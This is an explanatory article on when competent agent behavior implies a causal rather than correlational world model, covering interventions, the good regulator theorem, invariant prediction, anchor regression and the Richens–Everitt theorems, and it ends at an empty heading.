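# When competent behavior guarantees causal rather than correlational world models

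## What is the difference between a causal and a correlational world model?

A world model is enough information to predict how an environment responds to actions. A chess program has one if it can work out the position that follows a move. The model may be explicit, like a simulator that a robot runs before it moves, or it may be implicit and evident only from how well the agent behaves.

A world model can contain two kinds of knowledge. Correlational knowledge covers which things usually occur together, such as a falling barometer and an approaching storm. Causal knowledge covers what would happen if someone changed one of them. Holding the barometer's needle in place does not prevent the storm. A sailor who only wants a forecast can rely on the correlation, but anyone choosing what to change needs to know what causes what.

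An agent's success alone often does not show whether its world model is causal or correlational. But researchers have proved that some kinds of success require a causal model. Their theorems use a few terms from statistics and decision theory, and they revive an older dispute about whether good control requires a model at all.

### Variables, graphs and interventions

A purely correlational model contains only a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of values of several variables. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether it rains or how much a patient weighs. A joint distribution is enough to answer questions about association. For example, a shop can use its sales records to calculate how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to also buy floss (Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from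 the Causal Revolution*).

A causal model adds a graph. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training program as their running case. Education and motivation (L) affect both whether a person enrolls (A) and whether that person later finds work (Y), and enrolling may affect finding work too. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

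P(L, A, Y) = P(L) × P(A given L) × P(Y given L, A)

L is a confounder here, a common cause of A and Y that makes them correlate. If the learner cannot observe L, it is a hidden confounder.

An intervention is an outside change to how a variable gets its value. Fixing A at 1, written do(A = 1), means enrolling everybody whatever their motivation. In the graph, the arrow from L into A disappears. In the formula, the factor P(A given L) drops out and the others stay as they were, which gives

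P(Y given do(A = 1)) = Σ P(L = l) × P(Y given A = 1, L = l),

where the sum runs over the values l of L. The ordinary conditional probability P(Y given A = 1) adds up the same terms with different weights. It uses P(L = l given A = 1), the mix of people who chose to enroll, where the interventional version uses the mix in the whole population. All of this assumes that changing one mechanism leaves the rest alone. Wang and colleagues warn that the assumption can fail, for example when a treatment alters how patients report their symptoms.

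The change of weights can reverse a conclusion. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an artificial population in which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Physicians usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure, which helps resistant patients and harms the others. Of those who take the drug, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25 percent would survive, while 40 percent would survive if nobody did. The drug appears beneficial because about three quarters of the people who get it are resistant.

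Fixing a variable's value is the simplest kind of intervention. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses a wider class called local interventions, which change a variable's value based only on that value. Examples include shifting every object in an image ten pixels to the left, swapping true and false, and setting a variable to a constant. Richens and Everitt chose this class because one can describe such changes without already knowing the causal graph. Making Y depend on X, by contrast, would create a loop if Y already caused X.

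Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels: observing, intervening, and asking what would have happened. The toothpaste question is about observing. "What happens if we double the price?" is about intervening, and you can't answer it from sales records alone, because customers may react differently than they did when prices rose before. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about what would have happened without the aspirin. Wang and colleagues use a bet to show how the last two levels differ. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads instead of tails doesn't change your chances of winning, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000. You can answer questions about observing and intervening with a causal graph and its probabilities,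 but to answer questions about what would have happened, you generally need the exact functions behind those probabilities. Answers about interventions also determine answers about observations, but Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that the reverse almost never holds.

### One set of numbers, two causal graphs

Suppose a survey records whether people exercise regularly (X) and whether they sleep well (Y). Half of them exercise, so P(X=1) = 0.5. Of those who exercise, 80 percent sleep well, so P(Y=1 given X=1) = 0.8. Of those who do not, 20 percent sleep well, so P(Y=1 given X=0) = 0.2. Overall, 40 percent of people do both, 40 percent do neither, 10 percent exercise but do not sleep well, and 10 percent sleep well but do not exercise.

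Exercise may improve sleep, in which case the arrow runs from X to Y. Or being rested may give people the energy to exercise, in which case the arrow runs from Y to X. With the arrow from Y to X, the model stores P(Y=1) = 0.5, P(X=1 given Y=1) = 0.8 and P(X=1 given Y=0) = 0.2, which multiply out to the same four percentages. The two graphs differ only in what they imply about interventions.

| Quantity | X causes Y | Y causes X |
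|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1 given X=1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| P(Y=1 given do(X=0)) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| P(X=1 given do(Y=1)) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A campaign that gets everyone exercising raises the share of good sleepers from 50 to 80 percent if exercise causes good sleep, but leaves it at 50 percent if good sleep causes exercise. A hidden common cause, such as a relaxed job, could also produce the same survey results, and then the campaign wouldn't improve sleep either. The rows with "do" in them are the interventional structure, the part of a model that goes beyond what usually occurs together and specifies what happens under interventions.

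Something is identifiable if unlimited samples of the available data, together with the assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Richens and Everitt point out that, in a prediction task of exactly this form, the direction of the arrow is generally not identifiable from the joint distribution of X and Y, so a bigger survey would not help. The learner needs either further assumptions about how the data arise or data from a situation in which something has changed.

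### What competence can guarantee

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes and any goal it is given. Suppose an agent sees whether a person exercises, guesses whether that person sleeps well, and earns a point for each correct guess. The best policy guesses "sleeps well" for exercisers and "sleeps badly" for everyone else, and earns 0.8 points on average. An agent that always guesses "sleeps well" earns 0.5 on average. Its regret is 0.3, the difference between its average score and that of the best possible policy in the same environment.

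The best policy so far is the same whether exercise causes good sleep or good sleep causes exercise. A local intervention that flips X makes everyone who would have exercised stay at home, and everyone who would have stayed at home exercise. If exercise causes good sleep, sleep changes along with exercise and the old policy still earns 0.8. If sleep causes exercise, people sleep as they did before, so those who now exercise are mostly bad sleepers and the old policy earns only 0.2. The best policy is then the reverse of the old one and earns 0.8, so an agent that keeps the old policy has a regret of 0.6.

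If an agent is told about the flip and is known to have low regret, its guesses reveal the direction of the arrow without any need to look inside the agent. Some interventions are less informative. Under do(X=1), guessing "sleeps well" is an optimal policy whichever way the arrow points. It earns 0.8 in one case and 0.5 in the other, where every guess does equally well. An observer therefore can't infer the arrow's direction from that guess. How much an observer can recover depends on the range of changes the agent can handle.

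A guarantee from competence is a theorem that generalizes this inference. It states that if an agent's regret is low enough over a specified range of situations, one can compute a model of the environment from the agent's policy, whatever its architecture or training. Richens and Everitt proved such a theorem for agents that adapt to local interventions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves one for agents that pursue many goals in a fixed environment. The models these two theorems recover differ in how much causal information they contain. The 2025 theorem recovers transition probabilities, the chance of each next state given the current state and the agent's action, which may not determine which of two variables within a state influences the other.

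Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A lookup table with the right action for every intervention would satisfy the definition of having a world model, although nothing in it looks like a graph. Still, the result is stronger than the classical representation theorems of decision theory, which show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had certain beliefs and desires. Those beliefs may be false, and Richens and colleagues observe that one may even be able to assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random. The model recovered from a competent agent, by contrast, must match how the environment works to within a margin of error, because the agent could not have done so well otherwise.

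### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model goes back at least to cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to turn model-making "from optional to compulsory". They also concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival.

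In their setting, S is what happens in the system, R is what the regulator does, and together they determine an outcome Z. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. S covers the bird and the gun, R covers the events in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same, whichever outcome that is. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, borrows the example of a thermostat that passes this test by reliably bringing a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit.

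The proof first shows that all the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state of the system must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting probability toward the outcome that is more common overall would make the distribution of Z more lopsided and lower its entropy. This is impossible because an optimal regulator already minimizes that entropy. The regulator can therefore always use just one of these actions in each state, so its action becomes a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call such a function a model of the system. They admit that other regulators can be just as successful without being models in this sense, and describe those as "unnecessarily complex".

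So the theorem shows that the simplest optimal regulators do not randomize. It does not show that they contain a model in the ordinary sense, because a regulator that does the same thing in every state also does not randomize. Suppose a cellar is so well insulated that shutting the door keeps it at 12 degrees in any weather. The policy "shut the door" is optimal and deterministic, so it would count as a model of the weather even though it does not depend on the weather. Harwood and Richens and colleagues both raise this objection, and it seems decisive against the title's claim as most readers would understand it. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copies its input to its output would also qualify, however complicated the system.

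Wentworth also proposes a repair in which the regulator receives some data early, keeps a summary of it, and is given a decision problem only later. Suppose the regulator stores as little as it can while still making optimal decisions, and the possible problems are varied enough that any two different probability distributions over the system's state would call for different choices in at least one problem. The summary is then equivalent to the full distribution over the system's state, given the early data. The regulator needs the full distribution because any part of it could matter to the later problem. However, the distribution describes the state the system is in and need not include what an intervention would do. In the survey example, someone could hold perfectly calibrated beliefs about who sleeps well and still be wrong about the direction of causation.

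### Brooks's case for doing without

The best-known argument on the other side comes from robotics. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps sensing its surroundings has little need to store and update a description of them. He built robots from simple controllers that ran in parallel, each linking sensors to motors fairly directly. One kept the robot from hitting things, and another made it wander. Richens and colleagues set out to refute the idea that agents can become generally competent without a model, but they grant that experience has largely favored Brooks, since agents trained without any explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks. They also cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models anyway.

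Brooks's slogan overstated his position. In a later clarification, which *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) reproduces, he rejected the representation schemes of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals, but added, "There can, however, be representations which are partial models of the world." Critics at the time mostly disputed how far the approach could be extended. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts would eventually reach a limit.

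Research on artificial life has produced many simulated creatures that manage their tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the two. They define regulation as keeping the joint state of the agent and its environment within a "good" set indefinitely, from a suitable starting point. They then prove that an observer can interpret any agent that does this as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from sensor readings. A belief here is a set of possibilities, without probabilities. The theorem also covers the apparently model-free creatures, but the observer supplies the interpretation, and the model may be trivial.

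Brooks was writing about what a designer has to build into a machine, whereas a guarantee from competence concerns what one can infer from the machine's behavior, so both can be right about the same robot. The policy of a robot that only avoids walls may carry almost no information about its surroundings, and no theorem implies otherwise. The two views conflict only for an agent that copes with many different interventions or goals, because the theorems then imply that learning to behave that way is at least as hard as learning the model, even if no engineer built one in.

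## When is a correlational predictor good enough?

If an environment stays as it was in training, the best predictor uses every input that carries information about the target, whether or not that input causes it. Symptoms, for example, help predict an illness even though they are its effects. A predictor restricted to causes would lose that information, as Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. Causal knowledge starts to matter when the environment changes, but many changes don't make a correlational predictor less accurate, and others reduce its accuracy so little that it is still better than a predictor restricted to causes.

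### Shifts that need no causal knowledge

The best prediction of a target Y depends only on how Y is distributed given the inputs X. It therefore stays the same when some inputs become more common and others rarer, as long as Y's distribution given X does not change. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) call this kind of change covariate shift in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. Suppose a second survey on exercise and sleep deliberately recruits more exercisers, so that they make up 80 percent of the sample instead of 50. Exercisers and non-exercisers sleep as they did before, so the old predictions remain optimal whether exercise affects sleep or sleep affects exercise.

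Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, similarly observe that if all domains are reweightings of one another, a predictor that is optimal in one is optimal in all. This holds as long as the weights depend only on the inputs. A survey that recruited more good sleepers would break this condition, because its weights would depend on the outcome, and it would change the share of good sleepers among exercisers.

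The observation covers the optimal predictor, but not every approximation to it. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve may fit badly once most inputs come from a different part of the curve. Inputs can also move outside the range of the training data. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) note in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that learning then requires assumptions about how to extrapolate.

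Whether a change is harmless can be a causal question. Recruiting more people who exercise doesn't change the link between exercise and sleep, but a campaign that gets people to exercise may break it, depending on what causes what. Richens and Everitt can say that adapting to "covariate shift" requires causal knowledge because they use the term for interventions on the inputs. In their example, the target causes the inputs, and a learner must know this to adjust correctly when the inputs change. So a predictor can stay accurate after a shift without any causal knowledge, but knowing in advance that it will may require some.

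### A linear example

Let X1 be a cause of Y, and let X2 be an effect of Y, such as the reading of an imperfect instrument that measures Y. All variables average zero, and the noise terms N and E are independent of each other and of X1:

Y = X1 + N

X2 = Y + E

X1 and N have variance 1. In training, E has variance 0.25. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2 with the smallest average squared error.

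Predicting Y from X1 alone misses N, so the error is 1. The instrument helps because X2 - X1 = N + E, which is a noisy measurement of the missing part. N accounts for 1 of the 1.25 units of variance in that difference, so the best guess at N is 0.8 times the difference, and the best predictor in training is

X1 + 0.8(X2 - X1).

This predictor misses Y by 0.2N - 0.8E, which has variance 0.04 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2. Using the effect removes four fifths of the error variance.

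If the instrument deteriorates and E has variance v, the correlational predictor's error becomes 0.04 + 0.64v, while predicting from X1 alone still has an error of 1. The correlational predictor does worse only once v exceeds 1.5, six times its training value. Changes in X1 never affect its error, because the error does not depend on X1.

Someone who expects the instrument to deteriorate can replace 0.8 with a smaller weight w. The error is then (1 - w)² + w²v, which grows with v. If v is at most V, the worst case is v = V, and w = 1/(1 + V) minimizes the error there. That error is V/(1 + V), which for every finite V is below 1, the error from ignoring the effect (w = 0). So if the noise is bounded, the safest predictor still uses the effect.

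| Largest noise variance V | Best weight w | Worst-case error | Error in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| No bound | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary training can by itself make a predictor rely less on the effect. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, analyze almost the same system, except that the effect has noise of variance 1 and shifts by a different amount in each training environment. Least squares on the pooled data gives the effect a weight of 1/(2 + s), where s is the variance of those shifts, so the predictor relies less on the effect when the environments differ more.

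A bound on the noise doesn't limit the error if X2 stops tracking Y. Even if someone jams the instrument at zero, its average reading, the training predictor misses Y by 0.8X1 + N, which gives a mean squared error of 1.64. If the instrument jams at c instead, the error is 1.64 + 0.64c², which has no upper limit.

### When causal predictors are the safest choice

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that ignoring such effects is optimal when the possible shifts are wide enough. They call a set of inputs invariant if the distribution of Y given those inputs is the same in every training environment, and they assume it stays the same where the predictor will be used. Among all predictors, the average of Y given an invariant set then has the smallest worst-case squared error over all distributions that preserve this conditional distribution, subject to a technical condition on densities.

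The proof constructs a bad case for any rival predictor. It starts from any permitted distribution, keeps the joint distribution of the invariant inputs and Y, and makes the other inputs independent of them without changing the joint distribution of those other inputs. The new distribution is also permitted, and no predictor can gain from using the other inputs because they are now pure noise. In the linear example, this means shuffling the instrument's readings among the cases. The readings keep their variance of 2.25 but are now unrelated to Y, and the training predictor's error rises to 3.08, compared with 1 for X1 alone.

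The direct causes of Y form an invariant set if the environments differ only through interventions on other variables, and if each variable depends on its parents and its own independent noise. The most important condition is that no intervention changes Y's own mechanism. In the linear example, adding 2 to N violates this condition. The error when predicting from X1 alone rises from 1 to 5, but the correlational predictor's error rises only from 0.2 to 0.36, because the instrument registers most of the change. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data cannot confirm invariance in a new environment, and believe nothing substantial can be proved without such an assumption.

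An invariant set can also contain effects of Y. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) reports that the causal predictor is the unique worst-case optimum when interventions can set every variable except Y to arbitrary values. When fewer interventions are possible, some effects may be safe to use. Pfister and colleagues define a "stable blanket", which lies between the direct causes of Y and the full set of inputs that would be useful if nothing changed. It excludes the direct effects of Y that an intervention can target and anything downstream of them.

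Kühne and colleagues use the stable blanket to study people who respond to a prediction about themselves. An insurer might set premiums using a car's safety features and its color, both of which correlate with claims. Customers who add safety features lower both their premium and their risk, but those who pick another color lower only their premium. If the predictor uses only causes, customers can't lower their premium without lowering their risk. But they prove that, for two common types of customer objective, a predictor based on the stable blanket is never worse for the insurer than one based on causes alone. The stable-blanket predictor is guaranteed to be the best possible in the worst case only under further conditions. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) likewise gives a case where using all the stable inputs leads to a larger worst-case error than leaving one out.

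### Anchor regression

The table above runs from ordinary least squares to the causal predictor. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, turn that range into a method that estimates from the data which directions the shifts are likely to take. An anchor is a recorded variable that makes the training data vary and that no other variable in the system influences, such as the hospital a patient came from. The method splits a predictor's errors into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder, and minimizes

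average squared remainder + γ × average squared anchor part.

When the anchor is the hospital, the anchor part is the average error in each hospital. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. Larger values penalize predictors that are systematically too high in some hospitals and too low in others. As γ approaches infinity, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, which uses only variation that comes from the anchor. Instrumental variables regression recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects Y only through the inputs and is unrelated to any hidden confounder.

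Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the penalized error equals the worst-case error over shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training. The squared size of these shifts can be up to γ times what it was in training. The linear example fits this result if the training data record whatever produces E. The best weight is then 1/(1 + 0.25γ), so γ = 1 gives the familiar 0.8, and γ = 16 protects against noise with a variance of up to 4.

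The anchor regression paper gives an example with a hidden confounder H. The input is X = A + H + noise, where the anchor A is 1 or -1, and the target is Y = X + 2H + noise. H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but least squares gives about 1.67 because X is correlated with H. When a fixed shift t replaces A, the causal coefficient has a mean squared error of 5 for every t. Least squares has a smaller error until |t| reaches 2, twice the size seen in training. Anchor regression with γ = 5 uses a coefficient of about 1.29 and has a smaller error than the causal coefficient until |t| reaches about 3.5.

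The guarantee assumes that all relationships are linear, that a shift adds something to a variable without changing how the variables depend on one another, and that the noise keeps the same distribution. It restricts the target Y less than the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues does, because the anchor may act directly on Y or on hidden variables. The guarantee can therefore cover additive shifts in these as well, if the training data contain similar shifts. The causal coefficient has no such guarantee, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues construct a case in which a hidden confounder shifts and the causal coefficient does worse than least squares at every size of shift.

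### How large are the shifts in practice?

Nastl and Hardt compared predictors on 16 tabular tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. They used published research to pick out the features that almost certainly influence the target in each task. They trained models on either those features or all features, and tested them on the original population and a different one. Models with all features were more accurate on both populations in all 16 tasks. Five tasks included features that are probably effects of the target, such as high blood pressure when the target is diabetes. Adding these to the causal features improved accuracy on the new population in all five.

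Machlanski and colleagues reply that the features labeled causal were often the unstable ones. Nastl and Hardt had classed birthplace and race as causal features for predicting income, but the relationship between each of them and income changed considerably between populations. For many other features, that relationship barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the relationship between the target and its non-causal features reversed after training, and there the causal predictor performed better.

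The reply defends the theory, which Nastl and Hardt say they do not dispute. It is a weaker defense of causal feature selection as practical advice, because if a careful reading of the research doesn't turn up stable causes, most practitioners will not find them either. *When Shift Happens* (2025) points to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. It proves that good generalization then requires learning relationships specific to each environment, and shows that inputs that serve as proxies for the confounders can help, which would explain why adding non-causal inputs so often helps.

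Intensive care is a plausible case for a compromise. Drugs that raise blood pressure should do so in any hospital, but their correlation with mortality depends on which patients receive them, which varies by hospital. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) applied anchor regression and a nonlinear version of it to 400,000 patients from nine databases. When predicting a marker of kidney function, the nonlinear version reduced squared error by about 1 percent for four of the databases and about 3 percent for a Chinese children's hospital, the most dissimilar one. These gains are modest, though for some databases matching them would have taken about twice as many local patients. Choosing γ was also hard. Holding out one training database at a time usually led to a value between 1 and 4, which was too small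 for the most dissimilar hospitals. For the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 of its own patients did as well as the best model trained elsewhere.

The advantage of invariant predictors is clearer when interventions are stronger. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues predicted the activity of yeast genes from that of other genes, then tested the predictions on strains with one of the predictor genes deleted. In the 269 cases where the deleted gene correlated strongly with the target but did not cause it, regression on the pooled data made more severe errors than a method that searches for an invariant set of genes. On a dataset about schools, the same method did no better than pooled regression, probably because the environments were too similar.

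### Worst-case error and regret

Minimizing the worst-case error of a single fixed predictor is different from finding a policy with low regret in every environment. The causal predictor in the linear example meets the first standard when v has no bound, but it falls far short of the second. Its error in training is 1 when 0.2 is possible, so its excess error is 0.8. With a perfect instrument, X2 would equal Y and an error of zero would be possible, but the causal predictor's error would still be 1.

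No other fixed weight solves the problem. If E has variance v, the excess error of a weight w is

(1 + v) × (w - 1/(1 + v))²,

which is zero for only one value of v. A policy with low regret throughout has to change its weight, from 0.8 when v is 0.25 to 0.1 when v is 9. It also has to respond to where the change occurred. If the variance of N rises to 9 and the instrument is as good as in training, X2 deserves a weight of about 0.97. If someone jams the instrument, X2 deserves no weight at all.

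These responses contain information about how X1, Y and X2 are connected. The fixed causal predictor contains much less, since predicting Y from X1 alone would also be optimal if X2 were noise unrelated to Y. The theorems that recover a causal model from an agent's behavior therefore require low regret, and they apply to policies that are told which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that telling the agent only makes its task easier, because an agent that doesn't need the information can ignore it.

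## What must an agent know to adapt to every local change in its environment?

Richens and Everitt proved that a policy with low regret after every local change contains enough information to reconstruct the causal relationships that matter to its task. They also proved the converse, that anyone with a causal model can work out a policy that adapts.

Earlier theory had left the first half open. Judea Pearl, Elias Bareinboim and others had worked out when causal knowledge lets conclusions from one setting carry over to another, but they assumed that everything the learner knows takes the form of constraints on a causal graph. A neural network can exploit other regularities, and in many tasks those might be enough. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't settle the question either, because an agent may not need to know the effects of all interventions to choose well.

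### Three theorems

Richens and Everitt study an agent that makes a single decision after observing some of the variables in its environment, or none. A utility function then scores the result, based on the decision and some of the variables. A variable is an ancestor of the utility if a chain of arrows leads from it to the utility, even if the chain passes through the agent's decision. If an agent guesses how well people sleep, sleep is an ancestor because it determines whether the guess earns a point. Exercise is an ancestor if it affects sleep, or if the agent sees it before guessing.

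The shifts are all local interventions on the environment's variables and all mixtures of them. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random, with fixed probabilities. Adding noise to a measurement, for example, is a mixture of interventions that move the reading up or down by different amounts.

The first theorem concerns agents that choose optimally under all of these shifts. For almost all environments that meet two conditions, the agent's policies determine both the joint distribution of the utility's ancestors and the causal graph over them.

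The second theorem replaces optimality with a limit δ on the agent's regret under each shift. The policies then determine an approximate causal model. When δ is small, the error in each conditional probability is at most proportional to δ. The recovered graph may lack arrows for some weak links, but every arrow in it is also in the true graph.

The third theorem is the converse. Given a causal model that includes all common causes, one can compute an optimal policy for any utility function over its variables. This works after any local intervention, and also after changes that make a variable depend on different causes. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error.

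Together, the theorems imply that adapting well for one utility function requires enough information to adapt for any other over the same variables. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could help explain how training on a narrow objective produces general competence. The theorems do not show whether trained networks store or use the information in that form.

### How an agent's guesses reveal a probability

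In the survey on exercise (X) and sleep (Y), half of the people exercise, 80 percent of exercisers sleep well, and 20 percent of the others do. Suppose an agent observes nothing about a person and earns 1 for correctly guessing whether that person sleeps well. Someone makes the person exercise, do(X=1), with probability q, and otherwise makes the person sleep badly, do(Y=0). The agent knows q and the two possible interventions, but not which one took place.

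If exercise causes good sleep, the person sleeps well with probability 0.8q. The best guess changes from "sleeps badly" to "sleeps well" when this probability passes 0.5, which happens at q = 0.625. An observer who doesn't know the 0.8 can vary q, note where the guess changes, and calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If good sleep causes exercise, making people exercise doesn't change their sleep, and the probability of good sleep is only 0.5q. The best guess is then "sleeps badly" for every q below 1.

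The intervention do(Y=0) gives the observer known payoffs to compare against. It fixes the only variable that the payoff depends on, so the observer knows what each guess earns under it without knowing anything else about the environment. The proof always uses such an intervention, fixing all the variables at values for which some other decision is best, and then finds the mixture at which the agent's choice changes.

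A second mixture, of do(X=0) and do(Y=1), reveals how people sleep when they don't exercise. If exercise causes good sleep, the guess again flips at 0.625, which means 80 percent of them sleep badly. The observer now knows that good sleep has a probability of 0.8 under do(X=1) and 0.2 under do(X=0), so X must influence Y.

If the guess does not flip in the first mixture, the observer learns only that making people exercise doesn't raise the share of good sleepers above 50 percent. Mixing do(X=1) with do(Y=1) instead shows whether the share is below 50 percent. If the guess doesn't flip in that mixture either, the share is exactly 50 percent. When good sleep causes exercise, the same two checks for do(X=0) also give 50 percent. The observer can then rule out any influence of exercise on sleep, but still can't tell whether sleep influences exercise. An agent that sees nothing and is rewarded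 for guessing sleep doesn't need that information, and exercise is not an ancestor of its utility.

An agent that sees whether the person exercises does need to know how sleep affects exercise. Suppose that, with probability q, someone makes the person sleep well and leaves exercise alone, and otherwise makes the person sleep badly and exercise. When the agent sees an exerciser, "sleeps well" is the better guess if q × P(X=1 given do(Y=1)) is greater than 1 - q. The value of q at which the agent changes its guess therefore reveals how sleep affects exercise.

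| Agent sees | With probability q | Otherwise | Flip if X causes Y | Flip if Y causes X | What the flip reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | do(X=1) | do(Y=0) | 0.625 | None below 1 | P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) = 0.5/q |
| Nothing | do(X=0) | do(Y=1) | 0.625 | None below 1 | P(Y=0 given do(X=0)) = 0.5/q |
| X=1 | do(Y=1) | do(Y=0), do(X=1) | 0.667 | 0.556 | P(X=1 given do(Y=1)) = (1 - q)/q |
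| X=1 | do(Y=0) | do(Y=1), do(X=1) | 0.667 | 0.833 | P(X=1 given do(Y=0)) = (1 - q)/q |

### Working back from the utility

The same method works for variables that affect the payoff only indirectly. Suppose exercise causes good sleep, and 75 percent of people exercise when given a gym membership (W = 1). Then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65 percent of people with a membership sleep well. When the observer mixes do(W=1) with do(Y=0), the guess flips at about q = 0.77, from which the observer can infer the 0.65. The observer already knows how exercise affects sleep, so the only unknown is the share p of members who exercise. Solving 0.8p + 0.2(1 - p) = 0.65 gives p = 0.75.

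The proof repeats this step for one variable after another, starting with those that directly affect the utility. It distinguishes direct causes from indirect ones by comparing situations that differ in a single variable while interventions hold the other possible causes fixed. If a membership improves sleep only by making people exercise, the membership makes no difference to sleep once an intervention fixes whether they exercise, so the observer draws no arrow from membership to sleep. When a variable has more than two values, the proof uses a local intervention that leaves one value unchanged and turns all the others into a single value, so only one probability is unknown at a time.

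Neither the observer nor the agent has to see any of these variables. Richens and Everitt give the example of two diseases that doctors can cure but cannot observe directly. A doctor decides whether to prescribe a pain reliever, which works better for some combinations of the diseases than for others. An observer could cure one disease or the other, watch how the doctor's prescriptions change, and learn from this how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other.

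This is more than one might expect to learn from watching a single decision, since researchers trying to discover causal structure usually measure the responses of many variables to an intervention. Richens and Everitt hope people could one day use their approach to extract understandable causal models from AI systems that control things nobody fully understands, such as fusion plasmas.

### What the theorems assume

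The agent's decision must not influence any environment variable that affects the utility. Richens and Everitt call tasks that meet this condition unmediated. Weather forecasting is unmediated because a forecast does not change the weather, and most classification tasks are unmediated too. A thermostat's task is mediated because the thermostat changes the temperature on which its performance is judged.

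The best policy must also depend on the environment, a condition called domain dependence. The well-insulated cellar violates it, because "shut the door" is optimal in any weather. So does a task in which the agent sees everything the utility depends on. For example, if an agent has to guess how a person slept but learns the answer first, it can repeat that answer whatever happens to the rest of the environment.

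Besides the theorems' two conditions, the proofs require the observer to know the utility function, since it determines what a flip means. Suppose that good sleep causes exercise and that a correct guess of "sleeps well" earns 2 instead of 1. The guess then flips at q = 0.667 in the first mixture. An observer who thought both correct guesses earned 1 would calculate that 75 percent of people sleep well when someone makes them exercise, although the true figure is 50 percent.

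The observer also needs a list of the environment's variables that includes every common cause of any two variables on it. If exercise and sleep are on the list, and a relaxed job makes people exercise more and sleep better, then having a relaxed job must be on the list too, even if the agent can't observe it. The agent must adapt to interventions on every listed variable.

The agent must also do well after losing some or all of its inputs, because parts of the proof hide them. Richens and Everitt count this as a local intervention, but it changes what the agent sees rather than the value of any environment variable, so it is an extra requirement. The theorems don't require the agent to adapt to new variables or to a biased selection of cases, such as a survey that recruits only good sleepers.

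### What "almost all" leaves out

The theorems hold for almost all environments in a technical sense. We can describe an environment of a given structure by its conditional probabilities and payoffs. The exceptions are environments where these numbers exactly satisfy certain equations. If we drew the numbers at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of getting an exception would be zero.

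Richens and Everitt give an example with a chain X → Y → U. Y is normally distributed with an average of zero and a variance of X, and the utility is U = D + Y, where D is the agent's decision. Changing X changes the variance of the utility but not its average. An agent that maximizes average utility has no reason to respond to a change in X, so its policy contains no information about X's influence on Y. As it stands, the example also violates domain dependence, since the largest possible D is always best.

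Even if exact exceptions are rare, environments close to them may not be. If X changed the variance of a payoff-relevant variable and also slightly changed its average, a perfect agent's behavior would reveal the link in some mixture, but the behavior of an agent with a little regret might not.

### Agents that make mistakes

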